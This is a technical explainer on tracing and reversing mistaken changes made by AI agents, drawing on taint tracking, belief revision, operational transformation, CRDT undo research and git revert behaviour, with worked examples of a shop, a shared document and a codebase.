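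Goel and colleagues measured a similar effect in a web server. One server process handles requests from many unrelated users, just as one agent session may handle many unrelated tasks. In the main tests, Taser treated the process as clean again whenever it switched to a different connection. The researchers repeated the photo gallery case without this rule, so a tainted process stayed tainted until it ended. Removing the rule raised the number of wrongly marked changes after a week from 11 to 701 under both NoI and NoIAN, and from 0 to 126 under NoIANC. The numbers would have been higher if the server had not regularly replaced its processes with new ones.

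Giving an agent a fresh context for each task would limit the damage in the same way, provided nothing carries over from earlier sessions. Many agents write summaries or memory files that later sessions read, and those files can contain a wrong price. Each such file needs its own node in the dependency graph.

### Results with independent support

A change may depend on a mistake and still be right. For example, Agent B might read both the false stock figure of 120 and a reliable shelf count of 100, then tell a customer that the shop can supply 90 units. The message is in the affected set, but the shelf count is enough to justify it.

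*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) turns this into a rule for groups of agents that share conclusions. The system stores each conclusion, or belief, with a justification set, which lists the evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it. When someone finds that a belief is false, the system deactivates it and everything derived from it. If a derived belief still has at least one sound item in its justification set, the system tries to derive it again from the sound items alone. If this works, the system adds a replacement with a new justification set; otherwise, the belief stays inactive.

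One remaining sound source is therefore only a reason to try again. If Agent B had promised 110 units, the shelf count would still be sound, but it would not support the promise.

The published procedure mishandles chains of conclusions because it looks for sound sources before it adds any replacements. Suppose Agent B decided that the shop could supply 90 units, then booked a van based only on that decision. The system would re-derive the decision from the shelf count, but it would treat the booking as having no sound source because the original decision was on the list for removal. Working through the chain from the oldest belief to the newest would avoid this.

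He and Yu also show why an agent's memory belongs in the affected set. In their example, an agent briefly loses contact with a database, concludes that the database has crashed, and shuts it down. If an operator restarts the database but leaves that conclusion in the agent's memory, the agent shuts it down again. In a simulation with five agents and 100 services, agents made an average of 6.4 further errors per fault when only the services were restored, and 0.15 when the system also repaired the agents' beliefs. He and Yu kept the record of only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

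A greater uncertainty is whether the justification sets are complete. In the simulation, the model was prompted to name its justifications, and the safety argument depends on these links being recorded correctly. But a model may leave out something that influenced it. Agent B, for example, would probably list the price as a reason for the quote but might not list it as a reason for the word "premium". Stated justifications are good for prioritizing the most likely damage, but they are weaker evidence that everything else is unaffected.

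### Undoing only what followed from an action

Research on reversible programs offers a more exact definition of what to undo. Under *causal reversibility*, undoing an action means also undoing everything it caused, and nothing else. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to a simplified version of the programming language Go, in which processes run at the same time and send each other messages through queues.

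A queue makes unrelated messages look connected, because they have to come out in the order they went in. In one example, two processes send numbers to the same queue, one repeatedly sending 0 and the other 1. A third process divides 2 by each number it receives, and fails when it receives a 0. There may be many 1s in the queue around that 0. Stepping back through the queue in strict order to find the cause would also undo the sending of those 1s, though they had nothing to do with the failure.

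Oguchi and colleagues give each message a unique key and record the keys in the histories of the processes and queues. A program can then identify causally independent messages and reorder them, so that it can undo one without undoing the others. They prove that this reordering produces only states that the program could have reached by running normally. They also show that a rollback undoes no more than necessary.

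The same idea applies to agents that take jobs from a shared queue. If Agent A adds a mistaken job between two of Mira's, the mistaken job's position in the queue is no reason to undo Mira's jobs.

Within a single process, however, the method undoes as much as the broadest dependency graph would. Each process undoes its own steps in reverse order, so going back to one received message undoes everything that process did afterwards. An agent with one long context is like a single process, so the method would undo all 30 of Agent B's descriptions. The guarantee becomes useful when separate sessions do separate jobs and exchange only short, logged messages. Each session can then be undone without affecting those that received nothing from it.

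### Recording the links when the agent acts

Each of these methods needs a record made at the time of the change, because a model asked later why it wrote something can only guess. The survey *Always-On Agents*, which calls rollback the rarest capability, treats an agent's state as recoverable only if the decisions affected by that state can be rolled back too. It also says that actions outside the agent, such as a purchase, should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them.

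For each tool call, a useful record would include:

- the session that made the call
- the items it read and their version numbers
- the items it wrote
- any reasons the agent gave

The version numbers link each read to the change that produced the value. The session shows what else was in the context, so an investigator can start with the narrow graph and widen it if necessary.

Keeping such records can take little storage and processing time. Taser logged every relevant request to the operating system, about 13 million a day, which took up 1.9 GB a day on the test machine. Under heavy load, logging slowed a web server by about 7%. Searching a week of records took around an hour on the computers of 2005. Agents make far fewer than 13 million tool calls a day, though storing the full context of each call would add to the storage needed.

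The record should include reads that led to no change. If Agent B checks the stock, sees a false figure of 120 units and decides not to reorder, it writes nothing, so a dependency graph has no later change to mark. Taser has a similar limitation, since it doesn't work out what people would have done if the attack had never happened. With a log of reads, someone could at least see that Agent B read the false figure, and then check whether the shop is about to run out.

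## Undoing an edit in a document that others are still editing

Once someone knows which of an agent's changes were wrong, they have to undo them without disturbing anyone else's work. This is hard in a text document even if nothing depends on those changes, because every insertion or deletion moves the text after it. Developers of shared editors have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and most of what they learned applies to agents too.

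### Local and global undo

When several people edit the same document, *local undo* reverses the user's own last change, and *global undo* reverses the last change by anyone. Both are kinds of *group undo*, which means undo in a program that several people use at once. The more general *selective undo* lets a user reverse any change, however old it is and whoever made it.

A program can end up with global undo by accident. In SageMathCloud, an online workspace for mathematics, anyone who pressed Ctrl+Z right after a colleague typed removed the colleague's text. According to williamstein (2016), in *Multi-user sync-aware full document undo/redo*, this happened because the site relied on the undo command of its editing component, CodeMirror. williamstein wrote a replacement on top of the software that synchronises the users' copies.

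Prakash and Knister offered both kinds of undo in DistEdit, their toolkit for building group text editors, and found that global undo often confused people. Users didn't know what the last change was, and it might be on a page they weren't looking at. If two people type at the same moment, there may be no single last change, because different computers can record the two changes in different orders. Global undo worked well when a whole group wanted to return to an earlier version, or when everyone was looking at the same text and taking turns editing it.

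Agents make global undo even less predictable. If an agent is making several edits a second, the last change is nearly always the agent's, so a person who presses undo to fix a typo would usually remove the agent's edit instead.

### Moving the undo to the right place

Local and selective undo both have to reverse a change after other people have edited the document. Suppose the document contains the text "red lamp". The "l" is at position 4, counting from 0. An agent inserts "big " there, and then Mira inserts "A " at position 0, so the text reads "A red big lamp".

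The inverse of the agent's edit is to delete four characters at position 4. Running that on the present text removes "d bi" and leaves "A reg lamp". Mira's insertion moved everything two places to the right, so the deletion has to start at position 6, which gives the correct text, "A red lamp".

Programmers call this kind of adjustment *operational transformation*. It dates from 1989 and was first used to let people type at the same time. If Mira and the agent had inserted text simultaneously, Mira's computer would have received the agent's "insert at position 4" after her own insertion had moved the text, and would have had to change the 4 to a 6.

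Write T(X, Y) for the version of operation X that has the same effect after operation Y has run. X and Y must both start from the same text, or their positions can't be compared. The basic rules are:

- If Y inserted k characters before X's position, add k to the position.
- If Y deleted k characters before X's position, subtract k.
- If Y changed only text after X's position, leave X as it is.

With undo, it isn't obvious which edits to adjust for. Mira typed "A " before anyone pressed undo, so the undo seems to come after her edit and to need no adjustment. Chengzheng Sun's solution, in *Undo as Concurrent Inverse in Group Editors* (2002), was to treat the inverse as if someone had issued it immediately after the original operation, at the same time as everything that followed. The program then works like this:

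1. It creates the inverse, "delete four characters at position 4", which is correct for the text "red big lamp".
2. It transforms the inverse past Mira's edit: T(delete 4 characters at 4, insert "A " at 0) = delete 4 characters at 6.
3. It does the same for every other later edit, in order, and runs the result on the present text.

Sun and Sun (2009), in *Context-Based Operational Transformation in Distributed Collaborative Editing Systems*, express the rule with sets. The *context* C(O) of an operation O is the set of operations that had already run on the text for which O was issued. To undo O, the program gives the inverse operation O⁻¹ the context C(O) ∪ {O}, then transforms O⁻¹ against every operation in the document that isn't in that set.

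Sun (2010), in *Operational Transformation Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, holds that an undo should leave the document as if nobody had performed the unwanted operation, which is the same standard as the "right result" in the shop example. Operational transformation meets this standard for the positions of characters but not for the meaning of the text. If the agent inserts "old " before "lamp" and Mira then types "An " in front, undoing the agent's edit leaves "An lamp". The remaining characters are in the right place, but Mira chose "An" to fit the word that was removed.

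### Three properties of a correct inverse

The method works only if the inverses and the transformation rules are compatible. Sun's 2002 paper set out three *inverse properties*, IP1 to IP3. Here O is the operation to undo, X is somebody else's operation, and S · O is the document after O has run in state S.

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IP1 | S · O · O⁻¹ = S | Doing something and immediately undoing it restores the document. |
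| IP2 | T(T(X, O), O⁻¹) = X | An operation and its undo, taken together, don't alter anyone else's operation. |
| IP3 | T(O⁻¹, T(X, O)) = (T(O, X))⁻¹ | Transforming the inverse gives the same result as inverting the transformed original. |

IP1 fails if the program hasn't saved a complete pre-image. Suppose an agent makes a sentence bold when one word in it was already bold. If the inverse is "remove bold from the sentence", undoing the edit also removes bold from that word.

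*Concurrent Undo Operations in Collaborative Environments Using Operational Transformation* (Ferrié, Vidot and Cart, 2004) gives cases that break the other two. In both, the document starts with only the letter "b". User 1 deletes it and then undoes the deletion. User 2, who still sees the "b", types an "a" after it. The result should be "ba".

IP2 fails in this example if user 2's insertion reaches user 1 after the undo. User 2 inserted the "a" at position 1, and transforming this insertion past the deletion moves it to position 0. The undo also inserts the "b" at position 0, so the program needs a rule for which letter comes first, here alphabetical order. The "a" therefore stays at position 0, and the text becomes "ab". The deletion and its undo should have cancelled out, but together they moved the "a" from after the "b" to before it.

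IP3 fails if the insertion arrives before the undo. The document then reads "a", and the program has to transform the inverse of the deletion, "insert b at position 0", past user 2's insertion, which is now also at position 0. The same alphabetical rule moves the "b" to position 1, and the text again becomes "ab". Inverting the transformed deletion would have worked, because the deletion is still "delete the b at position 0" after user 2's insertion, so its inverse puts the "b" back at position 0.

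All the copies end up with the same wrong text in both cases, so a test that only compares copies would find nothing wrong.

This happens because, once the "b" is gone, the program can't tell from a position number which side of it the "a" was on. Prakash and Knister solve this by giving each insertion and deletion a *locator*, a marker that keeps its place among the others even after the text around it has disappeared. Ferrié and colleagues record an undo as a special operation, "undo this deletion", instead of as an ordinary insertion, so the program can use the original deletion to work out where the letter belongs.

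Sun and Sun keep the transformation rules but change the order in which the program applies them. If an edit would have to be transformed against both an operation and its undo, the program skips the pair, so the rules don't have to satisfy IP2. For IP3, the program transforms the original operation against the edits that others made at the same time, and only then creates the inverse. Their earlier rules satisfied both properties directly, but they found those rules intricate and inefficient.

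### Testing for conflicts or applying the inverse anyway

Two papers from 1994 took different approaches to selective undo when later changes affect the same material. Prakash and Knister move the original operation through the history to the end, and then run its inverse. The developer of each editor supplies a function that decides whether two neighbouring operations conflict, meaning that they can't change places. If the history is A, B, C and someone wants to undo A, the program proceeds as follows:

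1. If A and B don't conflict, it swaps them and adjusts their positions, which gives B′, A′, C.
2. If A′ and C don't conflict, it swaps them too, which gives B′, C′, A″.
3. It runs the inverse of A″ on the present document.

In the lamp example, swapping the agent's "insert at position 4" with Mira's edit turns the agent's edit into "insert at position 6", and the inverse of that is the correct deletion. If A conflicts with B, the undo stops and the user gets a message, unless someone has already undone B. In that case, the program removes B and its undo from a working copy of the history and continues.

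In Berlage's paper on graphical interfaces, undo applies the inverse to the present state as long as it can run there, whatever has happened in between. This often works well for drawings, because a command usually refers to a particular shape and still refers to it after other shapes are added. Prakash and Knister criticised an earlier version, which Berlage had published with Genau in 1993. Their example is a circle with a radius of 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. Undoing the doubling by halving the radius gives 2, a size the circle never had. Undoing both operations gives either 6 or 12, depending on which one the user undoes first.

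If nobody had doubled the radius, it would now be 4. Prakash and Knister's method doesn't calculate this result either. Both operations change the same circle, so the program reports a conflict and undoes nothing, which is the only reason the radius stays at 4. This is still safer than an unexplained radius of 2, but a program that reports too many conflicts is not very useful.

Early users of the DistEdit toolkit sometimes couldn't undo their own edits because it treated any two operations on neighbouring characters as a conflict. If Ann deleted a passage letter by letter and Bob then typed something right after it, Ann couldn't get any of the passage back, because her last deletion conflicted with Bob's typing and each earlier deletion conflicted with the next. Prakash and Knister tried treating neighbouring operations as independent, but then a user who deleted "b" and "c" from "abcd"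 and undid both could get "acbd". Adding locators removed most of the false conflicts without scrambling the text.

When a conflict remained, DistEdit notified the user and moved on to the user's next older change. Prakash and Knister also considered offering to undo the conflicting changes after showing the user the effect, since other people might have made some of them.

They also asked whether a conflict should include changes people made because of something they had read. Suppose one author edits a paper's abstract, and another reads it and then edits a later section. Prakash and Knister support Abowd and Dix's principle that a program shouldn't block an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing. The first author could retype the old abstract, so the program should allow the undo. This makes sense for people, but it means an editor's undo command won't find the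 kind of dependency that linked Agent B's quote to Agent A's price.

### Undo in replicated data types

*Conflict-free replicated data types*, or CRDTs, are another way to keep copies of a document consistent. Each device has its own copy, and any two operations that can happen at the same time must *commute*, meaning that they give the same result in either order. People can therefore work offline and exchange their operations later, and their copies will still match. CRDTs for text usually give each character a permanent identifier. To undo the agent's insertion of "big ", the software can use these identifiers to find and hide the four characters, without adjusting any positions.

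Copies of a document can still end up different if undos reach them in different orders. *Scalable XML Collaborative Editing with Undo* (Martin, Urso and Weiss, 2010) describes an example in a document made of nested elements. One user adds an element and then deletes it. Someone undoes the addition, and at the same time two other people both undo the deletion. The element should be invisible, because its only addition has been undone. But if the program undoes an addition by issuing an ordinary deletion, the element may be visible on one computer and invisible on another, depending on which message each received last.

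They solve this by giving each operation a counter that starts at 1, falls by 1 with each undo and rises by 1 with each redo. The operation has an effect only if its counter is above 0. In the example, the addition has a counter of 0 and the deletion has a counter of −1, so the element is invisible on every computer.

Sun and Sun describe two other ways to handle several undos of the same operation. In one, an odd number of undos removes the operation and an even number leaves it in place, like two switches that control the same lamp. In the other, only the first undo has any effect. These rules matter when an agent is repairing its own mistakes. Suppose the agent and Mira both notice a bad paragraph and undo it at the same moment:

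| Rule | After both undos | To bring the paragraph back |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | the paragraph is still there | nothing needed |
| Counter | hidden, with a counter of −1 | two redos |
| First undo only | hidden | one redo |

Sun and Sun like the odd-or-even rule because anyone who sees the wrong result can correct it with one more click. Nobody is watching the screen when an agent works overnight, so counting only the first undo would be safer.

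A CRDT must also keep information about every operation that someone might want to undo. To save space, Martin and colleagues allow undo only for fairly recent operations. Each computer tracks how up to date the others are, and once they have all moved far enough past an operation, nobody can undo it and the program can discard the information it no longer needs. The developer chooses how far back undo reaches, so someone who finds an agent's mistake a week later may be unable to undo it unless the limit is long.

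### Why exact undo works only for counters

A counter of −1 is odd because it means an operation has been undone more times than it was performed. *The Only Undoable CRDTs are Counters* (Dolan, 2020) proves that such oddities can't be removed without giving something else up.

The proof relies on an exact definition of undo. A CRDT is *undoable* if, whenever an operation p can run in a state s, there is some sequence of further operations q₁ to qₙ that leads back to s:

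s · p · q₁ · … · qₙ = s

An undo must restore the whole state, including any internal records that affect what happens later. The theorem is that every undoable CRDT is equivalent to a fixed list of counters. Some can go up and down without limit, and others wrap around like the hours on a clock. "Equivalent" means that the two data types have matching states and each can carry out the other's operations.

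The proof has four main steps:

1. Two devices can both run the same operation before they exchange messages, and their copies must still merge. So any operation that can run once can run twice in a row.
2. The same is true of an undo. Suppose p leads from s to a new state, and u leads back to s. Since u can run twice, its second run starts from s, where p is no longer in effect. So it must be possible to undo any operation before anyone has performed it.
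3. Every sequence of operations that can run in s therefore has an inverse that can also run in s, and they all commute. Mathematicians call such a structure an *abelian group*.
4. Dolan assumes that there are finitely many basic operations, so the group is *finitely generated*. By a classical theorem, every finitely generated abelian group is a combination of copies of the integers and of the integers modulo some number. These correspond to the two kinds of counter.

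Step 2 implies that no undoable CRDT can represent a stock count that must never go below 0, because the CRDT would have to allow subtraction even when the count is 0.

An undo can also override someone else's decision. Suppose a product has the tag "sale". An agent removes the tag by mistake and then adds it back. Meanwhile Mira, who is offline, removes it on purpose. In a common kind of replicated set, removing a tag cancels only the additions that have reached the remover's copy. The agent's re-addition hadn't reached Mira's copy, so the tag is still there when the copies merge. If the agent had done nothing, Mira's removal would have worked.

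A set that counts additions minus removals handles this correctly. The two removals lower the count from 1 to −1, and the agent's repair raises it to 0, so the tag stays removed. But if both removals were intended, the count stays at −1, and the next person to add the tag only raises it to 0, so the tag doesn't appear.

Dolan concludes that designers have to use counters, accept that some operations can't be fully undone, or use something other than a CRDT. Martin and colleagues attach counters to each operation. Stewen and Kleppmann accept a weaker definition of undo. Their method restores the value that the user sees, but its internal history never returns to an earlier state.

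### What mainstream products do

Stewen and Kleppmann based their method on a survey of Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online, Figma and Miro. They studied *registers*, items that hold a single value, such as a spreadsheet cell or the colour of a rectangle. In all six products, if two users change different items, each user's undo reverses their own last change.

When both users have changed the same item, only Miro blocks the undo, as it did with the coloured rectangle. The other five, like Google Slides, restore the value the item had before the user's own last change.

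That isn't correct undo by Sun's definition, since B's green would be there if A had done nothing. Stewen and Kleppmann think users prefer predictable behaviour, but the rule is riskier for bulk changes than for one rectangle. Suppose an agent changes 200 cells in a price list and Mira corrects 3 of them. Undoing the agent's changes one by one would also remove Mira's corrections, and she would have to search all 200 cells to find the 3 she had corrected.

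Stewen and Kleppmann's method reproduces the behaviour of the five products in a CRDT. The history contains two kinds of operation. A *set* gives the item a new value, and a *restore* points to an earlier operation and returns the item to its state just before that operation. Each user's device also keeps a list of that user's own operations that are available to undo, called an *undo stack*, and a similar *redo stack*. In the rectangle example:

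1. A sets the colour to red, and B sets it to green.
2. A presses undo. The program adds a restore that points to A's red, so the rectangle returns to its colour before that, which was black.
3. A presses redo. The program adds a second restore, which points to the first one. The colour just before the first restore was green, so B's green comes back.

Because redo returns to the state before the undo, a user can step back through old versions and forward again without changing anything. The history also contains enough information to rebuild the undo and redo stacks when someone reopens the document. This would be useful for undoing an agent's edits, since people often find mistakes after the agent's session has ended. Stewen and Kleppmann's implementation is a prototype for single registers, though they expect it to extend to lists and maps.

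Under the weaker definition of undo, an undone edit can still affect the result when people work at the same time. Suppose an agent changes a price from 40 to 60 and then undoes the change, while Mira, working offline, sets the price to 45. The register keeps all values that nobody has overwritten, so after the copies merge it contains both 40 and 45. If the agent had done nothing, the register would contain only Mira's 45. Still, neither value is lost, and the program can prompt someone to choose.

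### When one of the users is an agent

These methods assume that each user makes a modest number of edits and remembers them. An agent may make hundreds of edits for a single request, and the person who wants to undo them may not have seen any of them being made.

The editor first has to group the agent's edits by task. DistEdit could already treat a series of small operations as one action and select operations by author, time, or location in the document. An editor could also label each edit the agent makes with its task. Mira could then undo the renaming of the product with one command, and she could limit the undo to one chapter.

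Conflicts are harder to handle when undoing a group of edits than a single one. If some edits in a group conflicted with later changes, DistEdit undid the rest, on the assumption that users would prefer a partial undo to none. That is reasonable for removing the indentation from a paragraph. But if an agent has renamed a product throughout a document, a partial undo can leave both names in use. A better design would list the conflicts first and let someone choose between a partial undo and none.

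Large numbers of edits can also make transformation very slow. Suppose the agent and Mira each make 20 edits before they receive any of the other's. Sun and Sun give a formula for the work needed to transform Mira's last edit past all of the agent's, if the program saves no intermediate results:

(20 + 20)! / (20! × 20!) − 1 ≈ 138 billion transformations

Almost all of this is repeated work, which the program can avoid by saving the transformed versions of each edit.

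### Whose undo stack holds the agent's edits

If an agent works through a person's account or editor window, the editor probably can't tell their edits apart. If Mira fixes a typo and the agent then makes 300 edits, she would have to press undo 301 times to undo her own fix, which would also remove all of the agent's work. In Stewen and Kleppmann's method, as in most software, a new edit also clears the redo stack. If Mira undoes some edits to look at an old version and the agent types something before she redoes them, she can no longer redo them.

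If the agent has its own identity and undo stack, Mira's undo command correctly skips the agent's edits. But with purely local undo, only the agent can undo those edits, and it may no longer be running. Mira therefore needs a separate command to selectively undo the agent's tasks. Somebody also has to decide who may use that command, because undoing a task that a colleague requested affects the colleague's work too.

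Labelling the edits isn't enough if the undo software can't use the labels. Yjs, a popular CRDT library, uses global undo by default but lets developers restrict it to changes from a chosen source, or "origin". Stewen and Kleppmann tested this on registers and found that a later change from any other origin blocked the undo. If Mira had corrected a value after the agent changed it, Yjs could not have undone the agent's change.

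An agent that is told to restore a paragraph it deleted may also retype it instead of using the undo software. The words look the same, but a text CRDT treats them as new characters. If Mira was offline, correcting the old paragraph at the time, her corrections belong to the deleted characters and won't appear in the new ones. Giving the agent an undo tool and telling it to use that tool for repairs would avoid this.

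### A person's edit inside the agent's text

Suppose the agent has changed "red lamp" to "red big lamp", and Mira changes "big" to "bigger" by typing "ger" after the "g". If somebody then undoes the agent's insertion, the program deletes the four characters that the agent typed, "big" and the space after it, and leaves "red gerlamp".

Prakash and Knister's final rules would allow this undo, because they never treat two insertions as conflicting. The program removes everything the agent typed and keeps everything Mira typed, but nobody would want the leftover "ger". It should probably delete those letters too, since they mean nothing without "big". But if Mira had added a whole sentence to a paragraph that the agent wrote, deleting her sentence could destroy information that exists nowhere else.

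An editing program could sort most of these cases by the size of the person's edit. If the edit is only part of a word that the agent typed, the program would delete it with the word. If it is a complete sentence or more, the program would keep it and mark the place for someone to check. For anything in between, such as a corrected number in one of the agent's sentences, the person who made the edit would need to decide. As with a restore, the program should save the whole passage before it changes anything.

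The way the agent writes its edits affects how often this happens. Many agents change a few words by replacing an entire line or paragraph. If the agent had inserted "big " by replacing the whole line, the editor would count "red" and "lamp" as the agent's text too, and any later change to those words would be an edit inside the agent's text. The editor can prevent this by comparing the old and new lines and recording only the characters that differ. The undo then removes only those four characters, and Mira can change "red" to "dark red" without interfering with the undo.

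## Reverting commits that later code builds on

A bad undo can stop a whole program from working, because code in one file often relies on code in another, whereas in a document it usually leaves an odd phrase that a reader can fix. Programmers already have a good selective undo in `git revert`, which reverses the changes of one Git commit and keeps later ones. It handles the text of a program well, but it doesn't check whether the program still works.

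### How git revert works

Git reverts a commit using a *three-way merge*, the same procedure that combines two people's versions of a file. Evans (2023) explains in *How git cherry-pick and revert use 3-way merge* that Git does this rather than list the lines the commit changed and apply the list backwards.

Git reverts a commit with a three-way merge, which compares two versions of a file with a third, called the *base*. If only one version differs from the base at some line, Git takes the line from that version. If both differ from the base and from each other, Git reports a conflict. In an ordinary merge, the base is the original that two people started from. In a revert, the base is the unwanted commit, and the two versions are the current one and the commit's *parent*, the version just before it. The parent is the base without the agent's change, so the merge combines the removal of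 that change with everything people have done since.

Suppose the shop's website calculates delivery fees like this:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 8
    if total > 50:
        fee = 2
    return fee
```

An agent had wrongly raised the normal fee from 5 to 8. In a later commit, Mira raised the fee for orders over 50 from 0 to 2. Reverting the agent's commit compares these lines:

| Agent's commit (base) | Present version | Parent | Result |
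|---|---|---|---|
| `fee = 8` | `fee = 8` | `fee = 5` | `fee = 5` |
| `if total > 50:` | `if total > 50:` | `if total > 50:` | `if total > 50:` |
| `fee = 0` | `fee = 2` | `fee = 0` | `fee = 2` |

Git removes the agent's change in the first row, where only the parent differs from the base, and keeps Mira's change in the last row, where only the present version differs.

Suppose Mira had instead lowered the agent's 8 to 7. The base has 8, the current version has 7 and the parent has 5, so Git stops and writes both 7 and 5 into the file between conflict markers. Somebody has to choose one, or find out whether Mira meant "one less than before", in which case the value should be 4.

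The merge needs only these three versions, no matter how many commits came in between, whereas transforming a text edit means adjusting it for every later edit in turn.

### Revert and reset

The `git reset` command can also remove a commit, but it does so by moving the branch back. A branch is a line of development, which Git stores as a pointer to its latest commit. Moving the pointer to the version before the agent's mistake also drops Mira's later commit from the branch, so a reset is a kind of full restore. Git's guide to merging warns that a reset loses any commits made since the unwanted one.

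A reset also causes trouble when other people have copies of the branch. If someone force-pushes the reset branch, everyone who takes the new version loses the later commits from their branch. Anyone who still has the old version can bring back the agent's mistake with an ordinary merge. The Git manual (2026) tells users not to discard commits this way after sharing them.

A revert adds a new commit on top of the existing ones, and other people receive it like any other change. According to the Git manual, the working folder must normally contain no uncommitted changes, so a revert is also safer than a reset for uncommitted work.

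### A clean revert that breaks the program

Suppose an agent's commit adds a function called `delivery_days` to `delivery.py`. The next day, Mira writes a line in `checkout.py` that calls the function to show customers a delivery date. Someone then reverts the agent's commit.

In `delivery.py`, the base and the present version contain the function but the parent doesn't, so Git deletes it. In `checkout.py`, only the present version contains Mira's line, so Git keeps it. Neither file has a conflict, so Git reports success even though the checkout page calls a function that no longer exists.

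Researchers distinguish three kinds of conflict by their effects. The names vary, but the divisions in Shen and Meng (2021), in *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*, are typical:

| Conflict | What goes wrong | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | both versions changed the same lines in different ways | the merge itself |
| Build | the text merges, but the program doesn't compile | building the merged program |
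| Behavioural | the program builds but does the wrong thing | tests, if they cover the affected behaviour |

In a language such as Java, the missing function causes a build conflict, because the compiler looks up every function before the program can run. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the call, so the mistake might not appear until a customer opens the checkout page. A Python project therefore needs a test that opens the page, or a program that checks the code for undefined names.

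Behavioural conflicts can be much harder to see. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a text-cleaning method that mistakenly normalises spaces twice. Two developers notice, and each removes a different one of the two steps. The merged program compiles but no longer normalises spaces. A revert can cause the same problem. If an agent adds a second normalising step and Mira then removes the first as redundant, reverting the agent's commit removes the only one left.

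A failed test doesn't always mean the revert was wrong. Shen and Meng found only four behavioural conflicts, and in three of them the fault was in a test that expected behaviour the other developer had changed. If Mira wrote a test for `delivery_days`, it will fail after the revert because it tests something nobody wants any more. Someone has to read each failure before deciding whether to correct the test or the code.

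### How often clean merges fail

The best figures come from ordinary merges. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) repeated the past merges of three open-source projects, Git, Perl5 and Voldemort, then built and tested the results. Of these merges, 76% built and passed their tests, 16% had a textual conflict, 1% failed to build and 6% failed a test. About one in twelve of the merges that Git completed without a textual conflict therefore failed to build or failed a test.

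*Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) cites two earlier studies that used projects' existing tests to look for behavioural conflicts. One found rates from 3% to 28%, and the other from 6% to 35%. Tests can miss conflicts they don't cover, and they can also fail because of an interaction the developers wanted.

*Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) describes SafeMerge, a program that does not depend on tests but analyses the code to try to prove that a merge has no behavioural conflict. Among 38 merges that had no textual conflict but in which both sides had edited the same method, SafeMerge could not verify 5. Across the whole experiment, 2 of its 13 warnings were false, so at least 3 of those 5 merges were faulty.

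A revert runs the same merge procedure, but its failure rate may be different. Few people will have built on the agent's commit after an hour, but many may have after a month, and a revert that deletes a function can break their code. More than 90 of the 100 build conflicts that Shen and Meng examined arose because one branch used something that the other had changed, replaced or removed. They assembled these examples partly by hand, so the figure describes what causes build conflicts, not how common they are.

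Testing before the merge doesn't catch every conflict, because other people keep changing the shared code while the tests run. *Detecting Higher-Order Merge Conflicts in Large Software Projects* (Wuensche, Andrzejak and Schwedes, 2020) studied SAP HANA, a database with more than 30 million lines of code and about 800 changes per working day. SAP tests each change on a snapshot of the shared code before accepting it, which often takes several hours. Over 22 months, 54 build conflicts got through, and at least 16 of them involved a name that one change had altered or deleted while another still used it. A search over two months found no conflicts that made tests fail.

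The number is tiny for a project of that size, but each conflict broke the build for everyone. A revert carries the same risk. Mira could add her call to `delivery_days` after the revert's tests have started, so someone should rebuild the program as soon as the revert reaches the shared branch.

### Reverts of agent-written code

Developers seem to revert agents' commits less often than human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which compares agent and human commits within the same projects, reports that developers reverted 1.1% of commits attributed to Claude Code and 1.6% of human commits. The rate for Aider, another coding agent, was 0.17%, 82% below the human rate.

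Low revert rates are weak evidence that the code is good. Someone may have rejected the worst changes before they were committed, or corrected them later without a revert. Agents may also get easier tasks. The same paper reports that when a person fixed a bug in a file, the commit just before the fix came from an agent less often than chance would predict. For Claude Code, this happened a third as often as expected. But the measure counts only fixes by people, so it excludes agents' mistakes that other agents fixed.

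Such repairs appear to be common. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of follow-up fixes, reviews other work on agents' pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch into the main code. In one sample, more than half of the references from one agent's pull request to another's were for corrections. In another, 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. The paper also cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people and agents modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those changes are corrections.

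Someone looking for an agent's past mistakes should therefore search for later fixes as well as reverts. A later fix also matters when reverting the original commit, because the fix depends on that commit.

### The trap in reverting a merge

Agents often work on a separate branch, and someone merges the whole branch when it seems ready. If the merged code turns out to be faulty, `git revert` can reverse the merge in one step. A merge has two parents, one from each branch, so the user has to specify which one to return to. `git revert -m 1` selects the first parent, normally the main branch.

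The trouble starts when the agent fixes the branch and someone merges it again. Torvalds and Hamano (2008), in *How to revert a faulty merge*, describe a case like this one:

1. The branch contains commits A and B. Someone merges it into the main branch, finds a fault and reverts the merge.
2. The agent adds commits C and D to the same branch to correct the fault.
3. Someone merges the branch again. The main branch receives C and D, but A and B stay missing.

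This happens because a three-way merge compares both branches with the last version they share, which is B because of the first merge. Since B, the agent's branch has only added C and D, while the main branch has removed the contents of A and B. Git combines the two sets of changes, so the contents of A and B stay removed. If the agent had added nothing, Git would report that the branch was already up to date.

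Torvalds explains this as the difference between data and history. Reverting a merge undoes its changes to the files, but the merge stays in the history. The fix is to revert the revert, which restores commits A and B, and then merge the branch again to add C and D.

Reverting the revert is the wrong remedy if the agent has discarded A and B and rebuilt the whole branch on top of the current main branch. The new commits already contain everything needed, so an ordinary merge works. Reverting the revert first would bring back the faulty originals, which would probably conflict with the new versions. An agent asked to "merge the fixed branch" needs to know which of the two repairs took place, and it can't tell from the output of the first merge command, which succeeds in both cases.

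*Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt* (Yorav-Raphael, 2024) points out that people easily forget to revert the revert. It suggests making the reversing commit on the side branch instead, so that developers on that branch would notice their code was missing before they tried to merge it.

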